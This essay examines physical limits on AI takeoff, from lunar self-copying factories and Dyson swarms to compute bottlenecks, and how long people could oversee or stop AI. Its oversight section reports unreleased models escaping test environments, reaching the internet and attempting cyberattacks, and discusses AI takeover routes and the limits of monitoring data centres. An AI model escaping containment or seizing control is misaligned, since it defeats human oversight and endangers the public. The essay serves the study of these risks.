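To avoid launching a complete factory, Metzger and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, would start with 7.7 tonnes of machines that can't copy themselves. These would include excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control. The machines would use poor alloys to build a cruder set, 2.5 times as heavy. Better machines would follow over six generations, and the robots would gradually take over from their operators.

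Imports would shrink at the same time. The third generation would make 90% of its own electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of its electronics. After about 20 years and 12 tonnes of landed equipment, the Moon would have 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoids. Landing 41 tonnes and building as fast as possible could produce up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 humanoids.

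In this model, the pace of growth depends heavily on printing speed. Eight printers, each making half a kilogram an hour and running 70% of the time, produce about 25 tonnes of parts a year. At that rate, printing a crude copy of the first set, which weighs about 19 tonnes, takes roughly nine months. But the commercial printers available when the paper was written managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, at which a generation could take ten years. The plan is to make up the difference by printing moulds and casting most parts. If the robots also worked at a third of the planned speed, the mass landed would double to 83 tonnes, or the build-up would take another six to eight years.

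The model's weakest point is that Metzger and colleagues set its closure figures as targets instead of deriving them from a list of parts. They expect that making lithography machines on the Moon will eventually be no harder for robots than making them on Earth is for people, but so far only one company can build the most advanced ones. Their plan needs only basic chips, so it may still work for diggers and refineries.

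AGI would help most with the robots. Metzger and colleagues didn't expect human-level robots until 2050, and their plan needs a growing workforce of human operators until the machines can run themselves. Engineers would still have to spend time on the Moon or in test chambers learning how well refineries and bearings hold up in lunar dust and vacuum. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the industry's hardware and maintaining a crewed outpost beside it would cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

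### SpaceX's plans and what exists so far

SpaceX wants to build AI satellites on the Moon from local materials and launch them with a mass driver. Musk first described the plan in February 2026 and repeated it to investors in August (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). Robots would build factories there to make solar panels and radiators. Musk said this could increase the "intelligence launched to space" to 1,000 times, or perhaps a million times, the economy of Earth.

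SpaceX's investor filing describes a more modest plan, in which the company would ship chips from Earth, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Lunar factories would then reduce rocket launches but wouldn't increase the world's supply of AI chips. Musk's thousandfold increase would need either far more chip factories on Earth or a chip industry on the Moon, which the filing doesn't include.

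Neither the factories nor the mass driver exists. In its filing, SpaceX describes its lunar plans as "in early stages" and warns of "unproven technologies", Reuters reports. Starship, which would carry the equipment, was still making test flights in August.

Lifting a first factory off Earth would be fairly easy. NASA's proposed 100-tonne seed factory would require putting about 400 tonnes into low orbit, which SpaceX's Falcon rockets now do in two months. SpaceX has put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). But there is not yet a working seed factory or a way to land one.

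Patrick Suermann, an outside engineer at Texas A&M University, told Kovac in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that manufacturing on the Moon isn't a ludicrous idea. He argued that it would save fuel, which he described as the most expensive part of a launch. But at typical American gas prices, a Starship's methane costs well under $1 million, while launching 100 tonnes at SpaceX's target price would cost $18.5 million. A mass driver would save money mainly by replacing the rockets and the work of flying them.

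NASA is paying for some of what a lunar industry would need, though none of the contracts Osmonbekov describes pays for a factory. In November it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of delivery contracts over the next decade. It also awarded $1.3 billion to Blue Origin and two other companies for work such as testing communications, moving cargo and surveying the surface with drones. NASA plans to build power, transport and communications systems for a base near the south pole between 2029 and 2032, then make the base more habitable for astronauts.

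### Dismantling Mercury

The sun is the largest source of energy in the solar system, giving off 3.8×10²⁶ watts. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of solar collectors around the sun that captures most of that power. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how quickly machines could build one out of the planet Mercury. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and they assume only that self-copying machines and AI will be available within the next few millennia.

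The process begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material, and the collectors they make from it beam power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre
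- turning material into working collectors takes five years

Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. Going from one square kilometre to the whole swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the average doubling time is about seven months.

Growth can be this fast despite the five-year delay because sunlight near Mercury is so strong that each square metre of collector can launch enough material every year for about 135 more square metres. Putting 135 and five years into the lag formula gives a doubling every eight to nine months, or nearly 40 years in total, so the 31-year figure is rough. Cutting the delay to one year would reduce the total to about 11 years, while making the collectors ten times as productive would reduce it only to about 28.

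The calculation leaves out Mercury's temperature. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman points out that if the planet received the sun's full output and turned it into heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. Even if half the power went into lifting material and half became heat, disassembling the planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin and 850 years at 2,000 kelvin.

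But a swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest collectors made of iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would weigh 8 grams per square metre. The film for a full swarm would take about 0.1% of Mercury. If frames and other equipment made the collectors ten times as heavy, builders would need 1% of the planet and could lift it in about 14 years at 2,000 kelvin. They could also use asteroids, which have weak gravity and are spread out enough to cool easily.

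A bigger omission is the industry that makes the collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the number of automated factories never limits growth. They also assume complete closure, which NASA's team set as a goal, so the factories can make everything, including their own replacements. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* praises this kind of detailed physical planning as a way to study what future technology could do. Such planning shows that known physics allows an industry to capture a large part of the sun's output, but not when the first factory will be able to copy itself in space.

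### When space industry could overtake Earth's

An industry that starts on the Moon with 100 tonnes is tiny compared with Earth's. If both doubled at the same rate, the Moon's would never catch up. To catch up, space industry would have to grow faster than Earth's or keep growing after Earth's had stopped. Metzger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries and conclude that whichever one starts a space industry first would keep its lead.

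Heat could stop industrial growth on Earth first. On Binder's path, energy use would reach 600 terawatts, enough for one degree of warming, in about ten years. The next table shows how long lunar industry would take to reach 20 terawatts, the world's present energy use, and then 600 terawatts. It assumes complete closure and 1.7 megawatts per 100 tonnes, as in NASA's design.

| Doubling time | 100 tonnes to 20 TW | 100 tonnes to 600 TW | 250,000 tonnes to 600 TW |
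| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years (NASA, each factory builds its own copy) | 47 years | 57 years | 34 years |
| 1.4 years (NASA, all factories build together) | 33 years | 40 years | 24 years |
| 1.2 years (Binder, for industry on Earth) | 28 years | 34 years | 21 years |
| 7.6 months (tripling every year) | 15 years | 18 years | 11 years |

The last row uses the growth rate Metzger and colleagues assume once lunar industry no longer needs imports. They suggest this industry would pass American energy use 11 years after that point, but they don't show that an industry making its own chips could triple every year. The final column starts with the mass that could be landed on the Moon in one year using Musk's million tonnes a year to orbit, which would save 11 doublings.

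If superintelligence started a lunar industry at once and growth on Earth stopped at 600 terawatts, space industry would probably overtake Earth's in 20 to 40 years. It would take longer if lunar factories needed years to reach full closure, or if people let Earth's industry grow past 600 terawatts. Most computing could move to space sooner than most industry, because making a chip takes far less energy than running it for several years. Factories on Earth could therefore keep making chips for satellites long after the planet had become too warm for all those chips to run there.

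## What the limits imply for the speed of AI takeoff

Heat and space industry would matter decades from now, but a takeoff could be over long before that. Its speed depends on how fast AI improves, and adding hardware is only one way to improve AI.

### Three feedback loops

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or direct robots that build more chips. For each loop, it estimates r, the number of times output doubles when the total work put in doubles. Each doubling comes sooner than the one before if r is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

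The table combines their estimates with the production times given earlier. The last column comes from Forethought's study of physical limits.

| Loop | Time for one turn | r | Chance it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in compute or its equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | weeks to months | about 1.2 | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip design | two to three years for a new chip | up to about 4 | 65% | 100-fold to a million-fold |
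| Chip production | three to six years for a new fab and process, perhaps one year at best | 1 or more | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The feedback loop most likely to accelerate, in which robots build more robots, is also the slowest. Acceleration is likely because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. But r doesn't measure how long each doubling takes.

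The chip design estimate is based on historical data. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while computing power per chip rose a millionfold. That is 20 doublings of output for about four of input, so r was close to 5. Davidson and colleagues lower this estimate because designers have already found the easiest improvements. A better design also has no effect until a fab makes chips from it, so this loop can't run much faster than chip production.

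Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together, and at 90% for all three loops. These percentages are rough judgements and leave out regulation.

Forethought's figure of five orders of magnitude for chip production looks too high if people want to limit warming. From the end of 2026, AI's power use could grow only about 12,000-fold, or about four orders of magnitude, before its heat warmed Earth by one degree.

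### How long a hundredfold increase takes

A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is about 100.

| Doubling time of compute | Time to grow 100-fold | What could grow at this rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 13 years | American electricity during its second doubling, in Binder's main estimate |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | Chip output, if capacity under construction always equals capacity in operation |
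| 6 months | 3.3 years | Self-copying industry, within Binder's range of four to eight months |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | Lightweight solar power, if its factories took six months to build |

The world's AI compute has recently doubled every seven to nine months. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in four to five years. The growth in the second row is slower than this, but it would still be hard to sustain once AI chips were using the fab capacity that now goes to phones and computers.

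If compute doubled every year for 6.6 years, it would grow about a hundredfold. If chips also kept getting 40% more efficient each year, they would end up about 9 times as efficient, so power would only have to grow by a factor of 11. AI would then draw around 540 gigawatts, slightly more than the United States' average electricity use today. Without any efficiency gains, it would draw 5,000 gigawatts, more than the world's present electricity output.

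### Faster progress on the same chips

These limits do not set a minimum time for takeoff, because software can improve while the number of chips stays the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it is ready. Better hardware, by contrast, usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

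Software has been improving about as fast as hardware has been growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. For the whole process of building a model, these range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. At those rates, software improvements alone would match the effect of a hundredfold increase in chips within two to four years, even if AI research didn't speed up.

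Full automation of AI research might make progress much faster. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. 80,000 Hours cites a more modest estimate by Davidson that three years of progress would most likely fit into one, though ten years' worth is possible. If each year of progress tripled the number of AI workers the same chips could run, three years' worth would turn 10 million workers into 270 million.

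Researchers disagree about whether the software loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI has to improve quickly in two ways. It has to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will slow progress. It also has to do more work per chip, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread thinly over the newly automated tasks. In simulations based on recent trends, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency improved. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

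Cunningham and colleagues think the loop isn't yet strong enough. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its models made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That comes to 9% a point, and the engineers' estimate is probably too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

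Even a strong feedback loop needs time for each cycle. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at some fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation of AI took three months to train and test and was twice as good as the last, a hundredfold improvement would take about 20 months. Large training runs now take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without starting again.

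### How many AI workers the existing chips could run

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh supposed that a gigawatt could run roughly a million AI white-collar workers. Patel accepted the figure for the sake of the calculation, and neither explained where it came from. At that rate, the 50 gigawatts expected by the end of 2026 could run about 50 million.

Binder's requirement of 0.23×10¹⁵ operations a second for each worker gives a larger number. A gigawatt of H100s at full load performs 1.2×10²¹, so it could replace

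1.2×10²¹ / 0.23×10¹⁵ ≈ 5.2 million workers

| Estimate | Workers per gigawatt | On 50 gigawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dwarkesh's figure | 1 million | 50 million |
| Binder's requirement, H100s at 70% load | 3.5 million | 175 million |
| The same at full load | 5.2 million | 260 million |
| Binder's higher rating of each server | 9.6 million | 480 million |

The differences between these rows are small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing power matches a brain. Carlsmith's plausible range extends about a hundredfold in either direction, so a gigawatt at 70% load could replace from 35,000 to 350 million workers. The comparison also assumes that AI software uses each operation as well as a brain does.

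Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI was as good as those researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. This estimate fits Dwarkesh's figure, since Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

Developers wouldn't use all their compute to run AI researchers. Patel says they have been spending about half of it on research experiments, 10% on building the models they release, and 40% on serving users. If a developer with 5 gigawatts set aside a tenth for AI researchers, it could still run 500,000 of them by Dwarkesh's figure. According to 80,000 Hours, probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI today.

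### Whether experiments would hold research back

Half a million researchers would need chips for their experiments, because testing an idea in AI usually means training a model. If the number of researchers rose 50-fold and the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run only a fiftieth as many experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti used for tasks in the wider economy. Here it measures how easily extra thinking can make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula:

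research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for research and L is the labour of people and AI. If today's amounts both count as 1, γ is compute's share of research spending. When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort by more than a factor of

(1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

In a reply to comments on the work, Whitfill gave OpenAI's 2024 spending as $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so γ would be 0.59. Unlimited AI researchers would then raise research effort as follows:

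| σ | Most that unlimited labour could add |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.9 | 120-fold |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Nobody has a good value for σ in AI research. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI suggested looking at other industries, such as American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. With that value, AI research would speed up, but not by enough for an explosion. Manufacturing is a weak guide, though, because a good researcher can save compute by choosing better experiments, while a factory worker can't get more out of a machine by choosing more carefully which part to make next.

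Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If compute substitutes easily for researchers, developers should have used much more compute per researcher as a result.

The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, was 2.58. At that value, a developer uses about 28% more compute per employee when pay rises 10% relative to the price of compute. A software explosion would be possible with σ this high, even if the number of chips were fixed.

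For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu used the number of nearly full-sized experiments that research compute could run, instead of raw compute. The largest models have grown enormously, so each of these experiments now takes far more compute than it did ten years ago. This method gave a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the full-sized models in the same proportion.

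If σ is below 1, an explosion occurs in this model only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would have caused one. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

The second estimate is weaker evidence than it appears. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The first estimate has better data, but it doesn't account for the growing size of models, which is the reason to expect a bottleneck. There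 are only 27 observations in all, one for each company in each year.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. Whitfill has also suggested that σ might fall over time, so that an explosion could begin and then fade once σ dropped below 1.

Researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a model a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-size result well enough, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this in their formula but hold it constant, which assumes AI is no better than people at such predictions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small tests may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale.

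Some improvements also help only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of these, which would be hard to keep finding on a fixed stock of chips. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers knew they would soon have more compute, so they had little reason to look for methods that work without it. AI researchers who were short of chips would look for different methods.

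Developers' choices are some evidence that extra AI labour is worth its compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. It presumably wouldn't have shifted compute this way if running more experiments had been a much better use of the chips. But the share started very small, so this doesn't show what would happen if AI labour grew another thousandfold.

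Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes settling the question with an experiment. A developer could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

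### When hardware would delay superintelligence

The dispute over experiments is about how fast software can improve. Hardware could also delay takeoff later, if developers knew how to build a superintelligence but lacked the chips for it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a simple model of this.

In the model, software improves along a scale from 0 today to 1, the limit of current methods. AGI is at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without AI's help in research, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years, because progress becomes harder near the limit. If AI speeds up the research slightly, it takes 53 years. With progressively stronger feedback from AI to research, it takes 12 years, 2.7 years or about five months. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how strong the feedback is.

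Burtsev then defines physical headroom as the compute available when software reaches AGI, divided by the compute AGI needs. With a headroom of 2, there is twice as much as necessary. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. If compute grows continuously at a rate of g per year, there is enough for superintelligence after

t = ln(100/headroom)/g

counting from the date when the software for AGI is ready. Superintelligence arrives once both the hardware and the software are ready.

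Burtsev uses a growth rate of 0.25, or 28% a year, and the path on which software takes 12 years. The last column below instead uses a growth rate of 1.04, or 2.8-fold growth a year, which is close to the recent trend.

| Headroom | Hardware ready at 28% growth | Effect on the 12-year path | Hardware ready at 2.8-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | after 10 years | none | after 2.4 years |
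| 2 | after 16 years | superintelligence comes 4 years later | after 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | after 20 years | AGI comes 1 year later, superintelligence 8 years later | after 4.7 years |

Hardware therefore causes no delay in the first case. In the second case, it delays only the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and in the third it also delays AGI.

A growth rate of 28% a year is far below the industry's recent growth. It could happen later, if AI chip production already used all the EUV machines and ASML couldn't make them faster. At 2.8-fold growth, hardware would hardly affect the 12-year path, but it would delay the five-month path in all three cases. A developer would need a headroom of more than 60 to finish the five-month path on time. So the faster software improves, the more likely hardware is to limit the speed of takeoff.

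The actual headroom depends on whether training or running the AI takes more of the available compute. Running it seems unlikely to be the limit if a gigawatt can support a million workers, but training is harder to judge. Patel says Anthropic trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, not counting later reinforcement learning. A developer that trained AGI on 200 megawatts while owning 5 gigawatts would have a headroom of 25. If its compute grew 2.8-fold a year, it would have enough for a run 100 times larger after 16 months. But Patel also says that developers can't easily combine all their chips in one run, which would lower the headroom. The wait would be shorter if the larger run lasted longer or needed less than the hundredfold increase that Burtsev assumes.

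The model also leaves out experiments, so a shortage of compute restricts which systems a developer can use but doesn't slow down the research itself. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, this omission makes the model's fast paths too fast.

### What other models assume about hardware

Many takeoff models hold hardware constant, including Tadepalli's, Whitfill and Wu's, and the one in *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*. Tadepalli's reason is that an intelligence explosion on the timescale people worry about would be too quick for new chips to matter.

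Holding compute constant is sensible for a takeoff of a few months, but it leaves out a lot if the takeoff lasts two years. At 2.8-fold a year, the stock of compute would grow about eightfold over two years without any help from superintelligence. Models that hold compute constant may therefore be too pessimistic about slower explosions, even if they are too optimistic in leaving out experiments.

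Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version in which compute grows. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI better still. This could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so by itself. They don't quantify this effect, partly because nobody knows how much economic output rises with AI's abilities.

80,000 Hours sorts forecasters into two camps. The faster camp, represented by the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve its own software for 3 to 12 months and then turn to chips and robots. The slower camp, represented by Epoch AI's economic model GATE, expects chips and robots to drive an acceleration over 5 to 20 years, with software feedback contributing little. Much of their disagreement is about software, so someone could accept both camps' estimates of fab construction times and still expect either outcome.

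### Which limit matters at each stage

The timelines below start when AGI arrives and assume that its owners put growth first. They overlap because efforts to expand fabs, power plants and mines would all start at once.

| Time after AGI | Main limit on AI progress or on compute |
| --- | --- |
| First year | Compute for experiments and the length of training runs |
| 1 to 3 years | Chips and memory from existing fabs and fabs already under construction |
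| 3 to 6 years | New fabs, the parts for EUV machines, and power plants |
| 6 to 10 years | How fast industry as a whole can copy itself |
| After about 10 years | Heat on Earth, then the growth of industry in space |

Power could become the main limit earlier in places where grid connections take five to ten years. Chips could remain the main limit for longer if AGI is slow to learn skills such as making mirrors for EUV machines.

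If the software loop is strong and experiments don't hold it back, AI could pass from human level to far beyond it within the timescale in the table's first row, using chips that exist when AGI arrives. If superintelligence needs many times more compute than those chips provide, takeoff would probably take several years, extending into the timescales of the second or third row. A takeoff lasting decades would require both weak software feedback and slow growth in chips.

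## How long people could still oversee or stop AI

The oversight window is the period in which people can still detect, correct or stop what AI systems do. A slow takeoff would probably lengthen it, but people could lose control of AI well before it became superintelligent. They could also keep control of a superintelligence for as long as it ran on machines they could switch off.

Physical limits could give people longer to oversee or stop AI in three ways. AI will need people to run chip factories and power grids and to make repairs until robots can run the whole supply chain. Large expansions of computing capacity are visible in equipment orders, construction sites and power use years before they are finished. And a few suppliers, above all ASML and TSMC, could slow the growth of computing power if governments agreed that they should.

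### What AI still needs people for

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon lose their power supply. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for when AI no longer needs people to survive. Under her test, an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died.

To run without people, AI would first have to maintain and replace the power plants, buildings and chips it depends on. Better software could let more copies run on the same chips for a while. After that, AI would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build more power plants. To keep growing, it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from its factories.

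Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three milestones that an industry would pass on the way to full automation:

| Milestone | What would happen to output |
| --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Without people, it would continue, however slowly |
| Parity | Removing the AI would reduce it more than removing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase it |

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. In research, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies built enough robots and used AI in more places.

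Parity could matter more for oversight than self-sufficiency. Once an industry passed parity, switching off the AI would reduce its output more than losing the workers would. Governments would then find a shutdown very expensive, even though the AI still couldn't survive without people.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics, differ by decades on when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee thinks the chance that it happens within 20 years is below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

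Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are held back more by their software than by their bodies. Lee thinks they have far worse hands than humans do and break down too often to be worth using. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Binder's model starts with robots that already work and reaches hundreds of millions of them by the eighth year. The disagreement is therefore more about when a good enough robot will exist than about how fast robots can be manufactured.

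Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The chip shortage gives companies a strong reason to try, but trial and error is slow in a fab because each batch of wafers takes about three months.

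An AI economy might need far fewer workers than today's, and those workers might not need much skill. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people wearing cameras and earpieces, so that AI could direct them, could be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the other 1%. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but hopes that people wouldn't accept it.

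AI's dependence on human labour protects people only if workers can tell what they are helping to build and can refuse together. Cotra warns that AI might take over the world while it still needs people for important physical tasks.

People could also lose influence over the governments that control AI. Binder argues that states have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A fully automated state would not need citizens for either role, so it could ignore them, as rulers with enough oil money already can.

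### What outsiders can see

Today's build-outs give a lot of warning. Chipmakers order EUV machines more than a year ahead, and fabs and grid connections often take several years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to the episode summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

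Outsiders haven't found most of the world's AI compute, though. Epoch AI's public register covered an estimated 44% of it in September, so governments would need owners to declare the rest. Even the 1% outside large data centres would be 500 megawatts of a 50-gigawatt total, more than twice what Anthropic used to train Mythos, although many small sites would be much harder to use together.

Faster construction would also shorten the warning. If robots could build a fab in three to six months, as Binder expects for factories in general, outsiders would have only that long between groundbreaking and completion.

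A bigger weakness is that buildings and power use reveal little about what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one training a more dangerous model. Better software needs no new factory, so a takeoff driven by software could happen without unusual construction.

The chips already installed may be enough for dangerous capabilities. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. These incidents happened on hardware that companies already had, though they don't show that the models could have escaped human control permanently.

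Monitoring construction would be more useful once factories began to multiply, but Forethought expects this industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research and there is less data on how people do them. By the time construction looked unusual, the AI directing it might already be far more capable than the people watching.

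Forethought adds that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. If so, slow construction would delay those routes even if AI were already superintelligent.

### Slowing growth through suppliers

The idea of controlling computing through chip factories (fabs) predates today's AI. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* proposed regulating fabs to delay the simulation of human brains on computers. It noted that fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and argued the industry would stay concentrated because fabs are so expensive. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2015 TSMC was planning one for $26 billion. The supply of advanced AI chips is now even more concentrated, because it depends on ASML and TSMC.

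Governments could limit ASML's sales, but this would take years to have much effect. The EUV machines that chipmakers already had in March 2026 could support 70 to 85 gigawatts of new AI compute a year if they made nothing else. That is about what Patel expects the world to add in 2028. Limits on TSMC would work faster, because TSMC decides what its existing machines make.

If annual chip production were held at its 2027 level, the total stock of chips would keep growing. At 50 gigawatts a year, it would double from about 100 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 200 at the end of 2029. To immediately reduce what AI can do, governments would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already own.

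Controlling suppliers would work better for preventing an industrial explosion in computing than for stopping a software explosion. That control would lose its value if other countries, or an AI-run industry, learned to make the same machines.

### Two companies with much of the compute

Monitoring how chips are used would be easier if a few companies had most of them. Patel told Dwarkesh that OpenAI and Anthropic are together taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and could take 40 to 50% in 2027. If they have 5 gigawatts each at the end of 2026 and together take 45% of the 50 gigawatts added in 2027, they will have about a third of the world's total. Their share of computing performance would be higher, because newer chips do more per watt.

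An inspector could then learn a lot by checking two companies' records. But by Dwarkesh's figure, a third of 100 gigawatts could run over 30 million AI workers, far more than any regulator could employ. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments should handle superintelligence, warns that a very small group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

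Even with this concentration, these companies still face competition. Patel says compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from each. This lets the leading labs outbid others for chips. If a leading lab holds back its best models for safety reasons, rival products become competitive again and the lab earns less from each megawatt. It can then afford fewer chips, and less cautious companies can buy more. A rule that applied to every company would avoid penalising caution.

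### Making a law while industry doubles

Such a rule might take two years to draft, pass and put into effect. In that time, industry would grow by a factor of

2^(two years / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1 | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 2 | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 24 | 17 million-fold |

If industry doubled every month, it would reach physical limits long before the law took effect. World energy use would double five times in five months, enough to warm the planet by about a degree in the long run.

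Industry would start much more slowly than that. In Binder's main estimate, American electricity output first doubles four years after AGI, so it would grow only about 40% during the two years. Legislators would probably have time to regulate the first new factories.

Lawmakers might not have time to regulate the software. If AI researchers made three years of progress in one, as Davidson considers most likely, a two-year legislative process would span six years of progress at today's pace. By the time the law passed, the systems it was written for would be long out of date.

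Governments could save time by passing a law in advance that authorised a regulator to halt new construction if growth exceeded a set rate. A limit on the rate would also stay useful for longer than one fixed in gigawatts. If compute doubled every year and the law took two years to come into force, compute would by then have reached a ceiling set at four times the present total.

### Why states might not hold back

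A country that paused to write such a law could fall behind one that didn't. Binder notes that if industry doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons.

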